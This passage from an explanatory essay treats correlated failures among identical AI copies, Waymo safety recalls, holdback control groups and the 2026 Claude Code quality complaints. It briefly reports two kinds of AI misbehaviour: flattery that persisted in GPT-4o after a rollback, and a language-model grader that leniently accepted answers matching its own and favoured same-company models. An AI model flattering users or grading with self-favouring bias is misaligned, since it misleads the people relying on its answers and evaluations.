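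Smaller incidents can also serve as warnings if someone treats them as a reason to pause expansion. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. According to the city, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

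## Why do identical copies of a model fail together?

Waymo's cars held one another up in the San Francisco blackout, but copies of an AI system can also fail together without affecting one another. They share a model and a specification, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. This correlation makes the worst days much worse, though it doesn't change the average amount of harm.

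### The mean and the spread

Suppose a company runs N copies, and each fails on a given day with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. Each Xᵢ has mean p, and means add up however the copies are related, so the expected number of failures is

E[X₁ + … + X_N] = Np.

The variance does depend on how they are related. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of copies has correlation ρ, the covariance of each pair is ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1) such terms, counting each pair in both orders, so the variance of the total is

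Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing on a given day (p = 0.01), an average of ten fail per day. The standard deviation is about 3 if the copies fail independently and about 83 if the correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.7 (ρ = 0.7).

In one simple model of such a spread, each day there is a probability ρ that the copies either all fail or all work, and otherwise each fails or works independently. The failures of any two copies then have a correlation of ρ. With ρ = 0.7, no copy fails on about 69% of days, around ten fail on 30% of days, and all 1,000 fail on 0.7% of days, or two to three days a year. Those days account for 70% of all failures. A 30-day trial has an 81% chance of missing them, in which case the company would record about three failures a day instead of the true average of ten.

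Other failure patterns can have the same correlation, and most are less extreme. But a company that prepares only for the average number of failures will be badly prepared for any of them. Staff who can repair 50 failures a day have ample capacity when failures are independent, but far too little when all 1,000 copies fail at once.

### The effective number of copies

The same formula gives the amount of information in a group of copies. If σ² is the variance of one copy's result, the average of N independent results has variance σ²/N. With correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

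σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies whose average would have this variance:

N_eff = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 copies with p = 0.01.

| Correlation ρ | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Effective number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
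| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 63 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 83 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two copies, removes nine-tenths of the information in a thousand.

A canary of 10,000 complaints still counts as more than one or two tests, because copies of the refund agent handle different complaints. If the complaints are independent, the rule of three gives a sound upper bound on how often this agent goes wrong under this refund rule. But all the copies follow the same specification, so the canary tests only that one.

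To see the difference, let θ be the error rate that a specification produces. Before launch, the company doesn't know θ. If its uncertainty about θ has mean μ and variance τ², the share of errors among N complaints has variance

[μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/N + τ².

More complaints shrink the first term towards zero, but τ² is the same for a million copies as for one. If 1 in 100 rules has a serious hole, a company whose 100 departments each write their own rule will have, on average, one department with a bad rule. If all 100 departments use the same rule, there is a 99% chance that none has the hole and a 1% chance that all of them do.

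### Measured correlations between models

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. In each trial, the models answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by choosing between a true and a false answer. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for two different models. At those correlations, ten copies of one model would count as about 1.4 independent models, and ten different models as about 2.2.

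Because a language model picks its words partly at random, copies of one model don't make exactly the same mistakes. Raising the setting that controls this randomness from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between copies' mistakes from 0.85 to 0.54 for one model, with little loss of accuracy. A setting of 1.5 lowered it to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%.

Begin and colleagues also had copies bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where the price should combine what all the traders know. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single copy. Part of the cause seems to be preference optimisation, which trains a model on choices between pairs of answers. This training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. These results are good evidence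 about the effect of the training because they compare the same model before and after it. The exact correlations are less likely to carry over to other tasks. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that their figures could be inflated because models may have learned the same popular misconceptions from the same texts.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. Among the 71 models, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. Among the 349, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

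Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A company that picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* by Spiro (2026) reports higher correlations on forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three developers, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and all three models tended to overestimate "yes". By the formula above, three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent models. Some outcomes were probably in the models' training data, but removing the 27% of questions most likely to be affected left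 the average correlation almost unchanged.

However, this measure can make forecasters look more alike than they are. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome (1 or 0) is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave roughly 50% for every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but these come from earlier research on different questions.

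### What counts as independent?

Difficult questions can also make models fail together. Suppose two models never miss an easy question and each misses 40% of hard ones, independently of the other. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong on 20% of all questions. If their errors were independent overall, both would be wrong on 4% of questions, but they are both wrong on 8%, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between their errors.

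In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated the difficulty of each question and measured only the agreement that difficulty didn't explain. Most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost uncorrelated. Correlation between them appeared as Jo and colleagues added models from other developers, which got some of the hard-looking questions right. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models share flaws or the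 questions are just hard.

Copies of a model can fail together because of a flaw specific to that model or because every model finds the case hard. The cause hardly matters for blast radius, since a thousand customers suffer either way if a thousand copies get the same complaint wrong. It matters more when a company is choosing a remedy. A second model can help with a flaw that only the first one has, but probably not with a case that every model finds hard.

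### Waymo's flood and freeway recalls

A flaw can be present in every copy of a model even if only a few copies ever show it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The filing describes only this one incident, so about 0.03% of the fleet had shown the flaw.

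With a mechanical part, the share of defective cars can be small because the factory may have made one bad batch. Software copies all have the same flaw, so the number of incidents depends on

cars × share that meet the trigger × chance of failure when they do.

Engineers could have found the flaw in all 3,791 cars by testing just one on a track with a flooded lane, but not by running thousands of them on dry roads.

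A single trigger can also affect many copies at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, again with an estimated defect rate of 100%. It lists 13 incidents and mentions others. One car passed ramp closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more such incidents happened there on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, presumably because many cars met the same closures. Independent failures would have been spread much more evenly over those weeks.

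The flood incident looks like a specification error, since the car detected the danger but its rules apparently required it only to slow down. The freeway incidents are a mixture, because Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a specification error, but the second is an ordinary perception fault.

### One fix for every copy

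Identical copies share a flaw, but they can also share its fix, whereas a human driver who learns to stop at floodwater doesn't make other drivers safer. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo responded to one car's mistake by protecting the whole fleet. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when all its driverless cars could operate.

The restriction left the flaw in place but kept the cars away from the trigger while Waymo developed a permanent remedy. For the freeway recall, the company first restricted freeway driving, then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. The update began on 16 June and had reached every driverless car by 29 June.

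Shared flaws are also easier to reproduce. If the refund agent wrongly closes a complaint, an engineer can give the same complaint to any other copy and study what happens, though reproducing the error may take several attempts because a language model's output can vary randomly. With human staff, the company would have to find out which employees had misunderstood the rule and retrain each of them.

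An incomplete fix, however, leaves every copy exposed. In November 2026 Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that Waymo had already narrowed its cars' operating conditions on 6 November, so the restriction had not covered everything that could trigger the flaw. After further restrictions, the whole fleet had an interim remedy by 11 November.

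California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a final fix. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the problem as similar to that in the earlier recall, but similar behaviour could have a different cause, so the incidents don't prove that the June update failed to correct the original flaw. NHTSA is separately investigating whether a 2025 update stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses.

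Waymo's other November recall had a better outcome. In May, one of its cars correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo linked only this collision to the flaw, and it had updated the whole fleet by 6 November, before filing the recall. Still, every car could have made the same mistake during the more than five months between the collision and that date.

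### The debate over algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it in 2021 using a model of firms hiring from the same candidates. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate, independent evaluators would.

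An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is outstanding, and the firms choose in random order. Each firm can use its own staff, who rank the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, or an algorithm that both firms can buy, which does so 60% of the time. Otherwise, either method is equally likely to rank that candidate second or third. A firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is as follows.

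| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, the chance that either hires the outstanding candidate is 80%, compared with 81% when both use their own staff. If the algorithm ranks that candidate last, neither firm hires them. When the firms use their own staff, one may still hire the candidate after the other's staff rank them last.

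The loss here is small, and a somewhat better algorithm would eliminate it. If the shared algorithm had a 70% chance of ranking the outstanding candidate first, it would raise the total to 85%. The result therefore shows that monoculture can do harm even when each firm chooses sensibly, but it does not show how often this happens.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten remain jobless regardless of how the firms rank the candidates. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect, because every outcome depends on one ranking.

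Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. If a shared algorithm is only as accurate as each of the algorithms it replaces, those algorithms do better together because each adds information. A shared algorithm also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so firms learn less about the others. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms could combine all the algorithms into an ensemble, which would do at least as well as using them separately and often better, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

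The argument about jobs doesn't apply to refunds because it depends on a fixed number of places. A company can refund every customer with a valid complaint, so a second independent opinion can increase the number of correct decisions. If a customer appeals after a valid complaint is wrongly closed, another copy of the agent, following the same rule, will almost certainly close it again. An independent reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of valid complaints would reverse 90% of such closures.

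The number of applicants who get at least one interview isn't fixed either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of this agreement may be justified, since some applicants suit the job less than others. But using different models clearly didn't make the firms' decisions independent.

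Cohen and colleagues explain when running the same training process again produces useful variety. Sometimes a model gets a case wrong because of random choices during training, and a new run may get it right. In other cases the fault lies in the data. If the training data contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on them may reject that group. For a group that makes up a share p of the population, the chance that n training examples include none of its members is

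(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 1/p examples, the chance that the data contains no case of a type with frequency p is about 37%. Getting this below 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and training again on the original data doesn't help. A gap in the specification is even harder to fix, because new data won't help either if the developer judges success by the same faulty rule.

### Several models under one faulty specification

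The refund company could require two agents to agree before closing a complaint. Suppose the specification causes agents to wrongly close 500 in every million valid complaints, and each model also makes its own mistakes on 1% of the rest. The table uses correlations that Begin and colleagues measured on a very different task, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Who must agree | Closures from models' own mistakes | Closures from the specification | Total per million |
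|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Two copies of one model (ρ = 0.68) | 6,800 | 500 | 7,300 |
| Two different models (ρ = 0.40) | 4,100 | 500 | 4,600 |
| Two independent models (ρ = 0) | 100 | 500 | 600 |

A second model, particularly a different one, is worth having because it catches many of the first model's own mistakes. But it can't reduce the total below 500, because any agent that follows the rule correctly will also close those 500 complaints. If both agents agree, the company has evidence that they read the rule the same way, but little evidence that the rule is right.

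Using different models may still reveal that a specification is vague. If the rule tells agents to close a complaint "once the customer is satisfied", one model might take a week's silence as satisfaction while another asks the customer. The company would see from their disagreement that its rule has two readings. The formula G(open → F closed) has only one reading, so different models could all follow it and produce the same bad result.

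The company has to vary the specification as well as the model to catch that kind of error. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy, close to the 0.40 they measured between different models. This gives some support for varying instructions, but it is only a partial test because the roles changed how the agents approached a question and not what counted as a right answer.

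The refund company could also have the second agent judge closures as its human case readers would, by whether the customer got the money they were owed. That agent could then object to a closure that the original rule allows. A different developer's model would suit this task better than another copy of the first. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade the answers of others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it graded models from the same company especially leniently.

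## How can an error be measured when no unaffected group remains?

Once the refund agent handles every complaint, the company has no control group left and can only compare this month's results with last month's. The company can avoid this by keeping a holdback group, which is a control group that stays on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

### Separating the agent's effect from other changes

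Suppose 4.0% of customers sent a repeat complaint in the month before the release and 4.6% did in the month after it. This rise has two parts:

new version now − old version then = (new version now − old version now) + (old version now − old version then).

The first bracket is the agent's effect, and the second is the change that would have happened anyway. Without a holdback group, the company knows only their sum. If its human staff still handle 1% of complaints, and 4.5% of those customers write back, it can separate them:

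4.6 − 4.0 = (4.6 − 4.5) + (4.5 − 4.0) = 0.1 + 0.5.

The agent added 0.1 percentage points, not 0.6. Outside changes can also hide harm. If late parcels had become rarer and the rate in the holdback group had fallen to 3.5%, the agent's rate would have been 3.6%. The company would have seen a drop from 4.0% to 3.6% and credited the agent with an improvement, although the agent was still adding 0.1 points.

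More data doesn't reveal the cause of a before-and-after difference. With a million complaints a day, the rise of 0.6 points would be more than 20 standard errors above zero even if the company compared only one day from each month (a standard error is the typical random error in an estimate). The company could be sure that something had changed, but not that the agent was responsible.

The holdback group does need time. The standard error of a share p measured in n cases is

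√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.045 and 10,000 held-back complaints, the standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, twice the effect the company is looking for. After 30 days it falls to about 0.04 points. The company needs about 270,000 held-back complaints to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Collecting them takes roughly a month, and the company must then wait for the last customers to write back. A 10% holdback would collect enough complaints in three days, but it would have to run much longer to reveal slow harm.

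An effect of 0.1 points means about 1,000 extra repeat complaints a day. The agent wrongly closes only 500 complaints a day, so at least half of the increase must have another cause, such as replies that customers find unclear. The holdback group measures the total effect, but someone still has to read cases to find the causes. If wrongful closures were the only problem, they would add at most 0.05 points, and a 1% holdback would need about three and a half months to detect that effect.

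### Twitter's holdback group

When Twitter began using machine learning to rank posts in home timelines in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of users worldwide and kept showing them posts in reverse chronological order. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), a team that included Twitter employees, studied how the ranking affected political posts in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They compared the 1% group with a sample of 4% of the other users. Nearly two million accounts in the 1% group were active each day. According to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*, the study covered 11.6 million users from the 1% group and 46.5 million users with ranked timelines.

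For any set of posts, the researchers calculated

amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users who saw the posts ÷ share of held-back users who saw them) − 1.

A user "saw" a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification of 0% means the ranking did not change reach, and 100% means the ranking doubled it.

The researchers applied this measure to posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. Amplification was 167% for Canada's Conservatives and 43% for its Liberals, and 176% for Britain's Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

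The party differences disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians. Both results can be true because a party's combined reach also depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. Among American news sources, the ranking amplified strongly right-leaning ones slightly more than left-leaning ones, but this depended on which of two media-bias ratings the researchers used.

The holdback group allowed Twitter to study a release four years after it happened. A before-and-after comparison would have been nearly useless, since the politicians, their audiences and the news had changed between 2016 and 2020. But the study doesn't explain why the ranking favoured some parties, and whether this was a specification error depends on what Twitter wanted the ranking to do. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that some researchers, including former Twitter scientists,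 consider such effects deceptively hard to measure because ranking algorithms learn from users' preferences.

The ranking also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve it. The study therefore measures the 2020 ranking, not the version Twitter released in 2016.

### Contaminated control groups

Users in Twitter's holdback group still saw posts that other people had shared, and most of those people had ranked timelines. Posts promoted by the ranking could therefore reach the holdback group too. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the ranking's effect.

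A holdback group is especially prone to this problem because nearly everyone its members deal with has the new version. Suppose the refund company's customers tell one another that complaints now get closed too quickly, which makes held-back customers more likely to write again. If this caused 0.2 points of the holdback group's 0.5-point rise, those points would also be due to the agent, and its full effect would be 0.3 points rather than 0.1. The company could reduce this contamination by holding back whole towns, so that people who talk to each other mostly have the same version, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

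Overlapping rollouts can also leave almost no cases untouched by any change. Suppose the company changes the agent's instructions, the complaint form and the help-line script in the same month, and holds back a separate random 1% of complaints from each change. Of a million complaints, 10,000 miss any one change, about 100 miss any particular pair, and only about one misses all three. The company can still test each change fairly, because the complaints with that change and those without it have the same mix of the other two. But it can learn very little about how the three work together unless it also keeps a group that gets none of them.

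### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its work had gotten worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes.

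| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users preferred slower, better answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn |
| Word limits on the model's messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The word limits are the clearest specification error. Anthropic instructed the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Anthropic had tested this instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. It later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The loss of old reasoning was an ordinary bug. Anthropic had chosen the lower reasoning setting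 deliberately and later judged it the wrong trade-off.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The first two overlapped for 12 days. Someone who returned to an old session on 8 April would still have encountered the deletion bug and could have concluded that restoring the reasoning setting had made no difference.

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to find. One ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They needed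 more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. It has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to test every change to the instructions more broadly. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get gradual rollouts and waiting periods. These steps should help, but overlapping rollouts can still obscure each other's effects unless the company records which changes each user has.

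### Reconstructing a missing baseline

Without a holdback group, researchers can sometimes estimate the baseline from earlier data. Nobody kept a random group of scientists away from ChatGPT after its release in November 2022. To estimate how many papers scientists write with such tools, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method for estimating excess deaths during the Covid pandemic.

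They collected 14.4 million English-language abstracts from the biomedical library PubMed, dating from 2010 to mid-2024, and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 forward to 2024. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. If q is the projected share and p the observed one, the excess is

δ = p − q.

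The share of abstracts containing the word "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts had passed through a language model. The rarer word "delves" was 28 times as common as projected. Combining 222 such style words gave an excess of 11.1 points, and a separate set of ten common words gave 11.0. Kobak and colleagues conclude that language models processed at least 10% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share could be higher because a processed abstract may contain none of these words.

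As a check, the method was applied to earlier years, and no word from 2013 to 2019 exceeded its projection by more than one point. Words such as "pandemic" rose sharply from 2020, but nearly all of those described the subject of the research, while nearly all the excess words of 2024 were stylistic. A new research topic is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Scientists who never use a language model might still pick up its characteristic words from other papers, which would inflate the estimate.

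The method works here because the effect is so much larger than the usual changes. Extending a line through two yearly figures by two more years gives

projection for 2024 = 3 × (2022 figure) − 2 × (2021 figure).

If each figure varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of s, the projection has a standard deviation of s√(3² + 2²), or about 3.6s. If the refund company's rate of repeat complaints varied by 0.2 points from year to year, the projection would typically be wrong by about 0.7 points, which is too much to detect an effect of 0.1 points.

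The baseline also becomes less useful as it ages. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had excess vocabulary of this kind by the end of 2025. It uses a new method and analyzes full papers rather than abstracts, so the jump from 10% to 89% isn't a simple trend. But if the estimate is roughly right, few unaffected papers remain for comparison, and any projection has to start from writing habits that are several years old.

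### Waymo and the school buses

Sometimes an outside standard can replace the missing unaffected group. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers 3,067 vehicles, all of them estimated to have the defect. The vehicles ran software that Waymo released on 20 August, deployed broadly in mid-September and began replacing on 5 November.

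The cars had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The rule predated the August release, which changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on to clear the way. The specification wrongly gave clearing the way priority over staying stopped, but according to Waymo this error had no such effect until another part of the software changed.

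Outsiders made the problem public, and Waymo's engineers found its cause. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of one incident in September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September and considers other cases likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's monitoring recorded an event that day, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing an increase in such events. The filing gives no exact day, so they may have done so before or after the federal investigation began.

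News from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its buses. The drivers had reported nothing, but the district found 20 cases since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Comparing updated cars with each other could not have exposed the error, because every car had it. Waymo's comparison over time helped, but the August release coincided with the start of the school year. Cars would have met more school buses in September whatever software they ran, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and how the company had learned of each incident.

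Traffic law made it possible to recognise an error without any comparison. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped, so a single recording of a car driving past is enough to show an error. The cameras on the buses belonged to the school district, which meant the evidence didn't depend on what Waymo chose to monitor.

Waymo preferred to compare its cars with human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin had numbered more than 10,000 a year. That may be true, but people also drive far more cars past school buses, so the totals don't show who breaks the law more often per encounter.

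### Which incidents came after the fix?

Waymo started updating its cars on 5 November 2025 and finished on 17 November, but reports that violations continued "after the fix" mix up these two dates. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district dated 20 November, counts 19 violations. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have received the new software yet, so these five don't prove that it failed. Waymo says the original flaw last led to a citation on 14 November.

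Later incidents are better evidence. techyes' *Waymo school buses probe* dates one to 1 December, based on what the district told Reuters, but it is a repost and therefore a weak source. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, lists incidents on 12 and 14 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* adds one on 25 March.

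| Date | Reported incidents in Austin | Did every car have the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 November 2025 | 5 | Only from 17 November |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 | Yes |
| 12 January 2026 | 1 | Yes |
| 14 January 2026 | 1 | Yes |
| 25 March 2026 | 1 | Yes |

The list is probably incomplete, since CBS News had counted at least four post-update violations by late January. The incidents may also have different causes. On 12 January, the car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The update may therefore have corrected the original rule while the cars continued to break the law for other reasons.

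In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate in 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most incidents happened after November 2025. The published Austin figures don't show this. The district had counted 19 by 20 November, and *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) gives a total of about two dozen by January. NHTSA may know of more incidents or may have excluded some of the early ones. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation.

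### Which baseline should a company keep?

A company that plans ahead has several ways to avoid relying on a before-and-after comparison.

| Option | At the refund company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holdback group | Staff still handle 1% of complaints | Slow to reveal rare errors, and open to contamination |
| Staggered release by region | The north gets the agent a month before the south | The baseline disappears when the last region switches |
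| Keeping the old version running | Staff also decide a sample of the agent's cases, without acting on them | Doesn't show how customers would have reacted |
| External standard | Auditors check closed complaints against the law on refunds | Exists only for some kinds of harm |

With a staggered release, the company compares the changes in the two regions. If repeat complaints rise from 4.0% to 4.6% in the north and from 3.8% to 4.3% in the south, the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that both rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount, so a postal strike in the north would look like harm from the agent. Dividing the country into many regions and choosing their order at random would make the estimate less sensitive to a strike in any one of them.

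Keeping the old version running lets evaluators compare it with the new one on the same cases. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared users' ranked Twitter timelines with their chronological ones and found that the ranking amplified Elon Musk more than any other account. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Twitter still offered the chronological timeline. However, years of using a ranked timeline may change which accounts someone follows, and switching to the chronological timeline doesn't undo that.

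An external standard can also reveal an error that both versions share, such as the flattery that remained after OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. The refund company should use such a standard for wrongful closures, which an auditor can recognise case by case. Twitter needed its holdback group because no law sets how often a timeline should show each political party. The refund company also needs a holdback group to measure effects such as a change in repeat complaints, where no single case proves an error.

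### The cost and fairness of holding people back

Customers in a holdback group may miss out on an improvement. Suppose a better agent would pay valid refunds that staff wrongly refuse in 1 of every 1,000 complaints. With a 1% holdback, ten customers a day would miss a $40 refund, losing $12,000 in total over 30 days. The company could largely repair this by running the new agent on those complaints afterwards and paying what it owes. The undetected error in the running example costs customers $20,000 a day, so a month-long holdback is easy to justify.

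The argument weakens once the company knows which version is better. Before then, either group might be getting the better service, and in the example with repeat complaints, the held-back customers were. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being held back, but a permanent group makes the same people bear any loss for years. Rotating the membership spreads the loss but hides harm that builds up slowly in one person. A reasonable compromise is to give the group a fixed end date and decide then whether to renew it.

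Some improvements are too important to withhold from a comparison group. If Waymo had left the old software in 1% of its cars to measure the school-bus fix, about 31 cars would have kept a known flaw that endangered children. The company would also have learned very little, because the Austin district was recording about 1.5 violations a week from the whole local fleet. At that rate, 1% of those cars would have produced about one violation every 15 months.

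## How far do permission limits contain an undetected error?

A staged rollout limits harm only if somebody eventually notices the error. A permission limit restricts what a copy can reach, spend or change, and software or people outside the model enforce it. Most such limits work even if nobody learns that the specification is wrong. Suppose the refund company's payment system caps the agent's payments at $50,000 a day, and the agent's access ends after 30 days. The agent can then pay out at most $1.5 million by mistake. Without the end date, the same daily cap would allow more than $18 million in a year.

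### Kinds of permission limit

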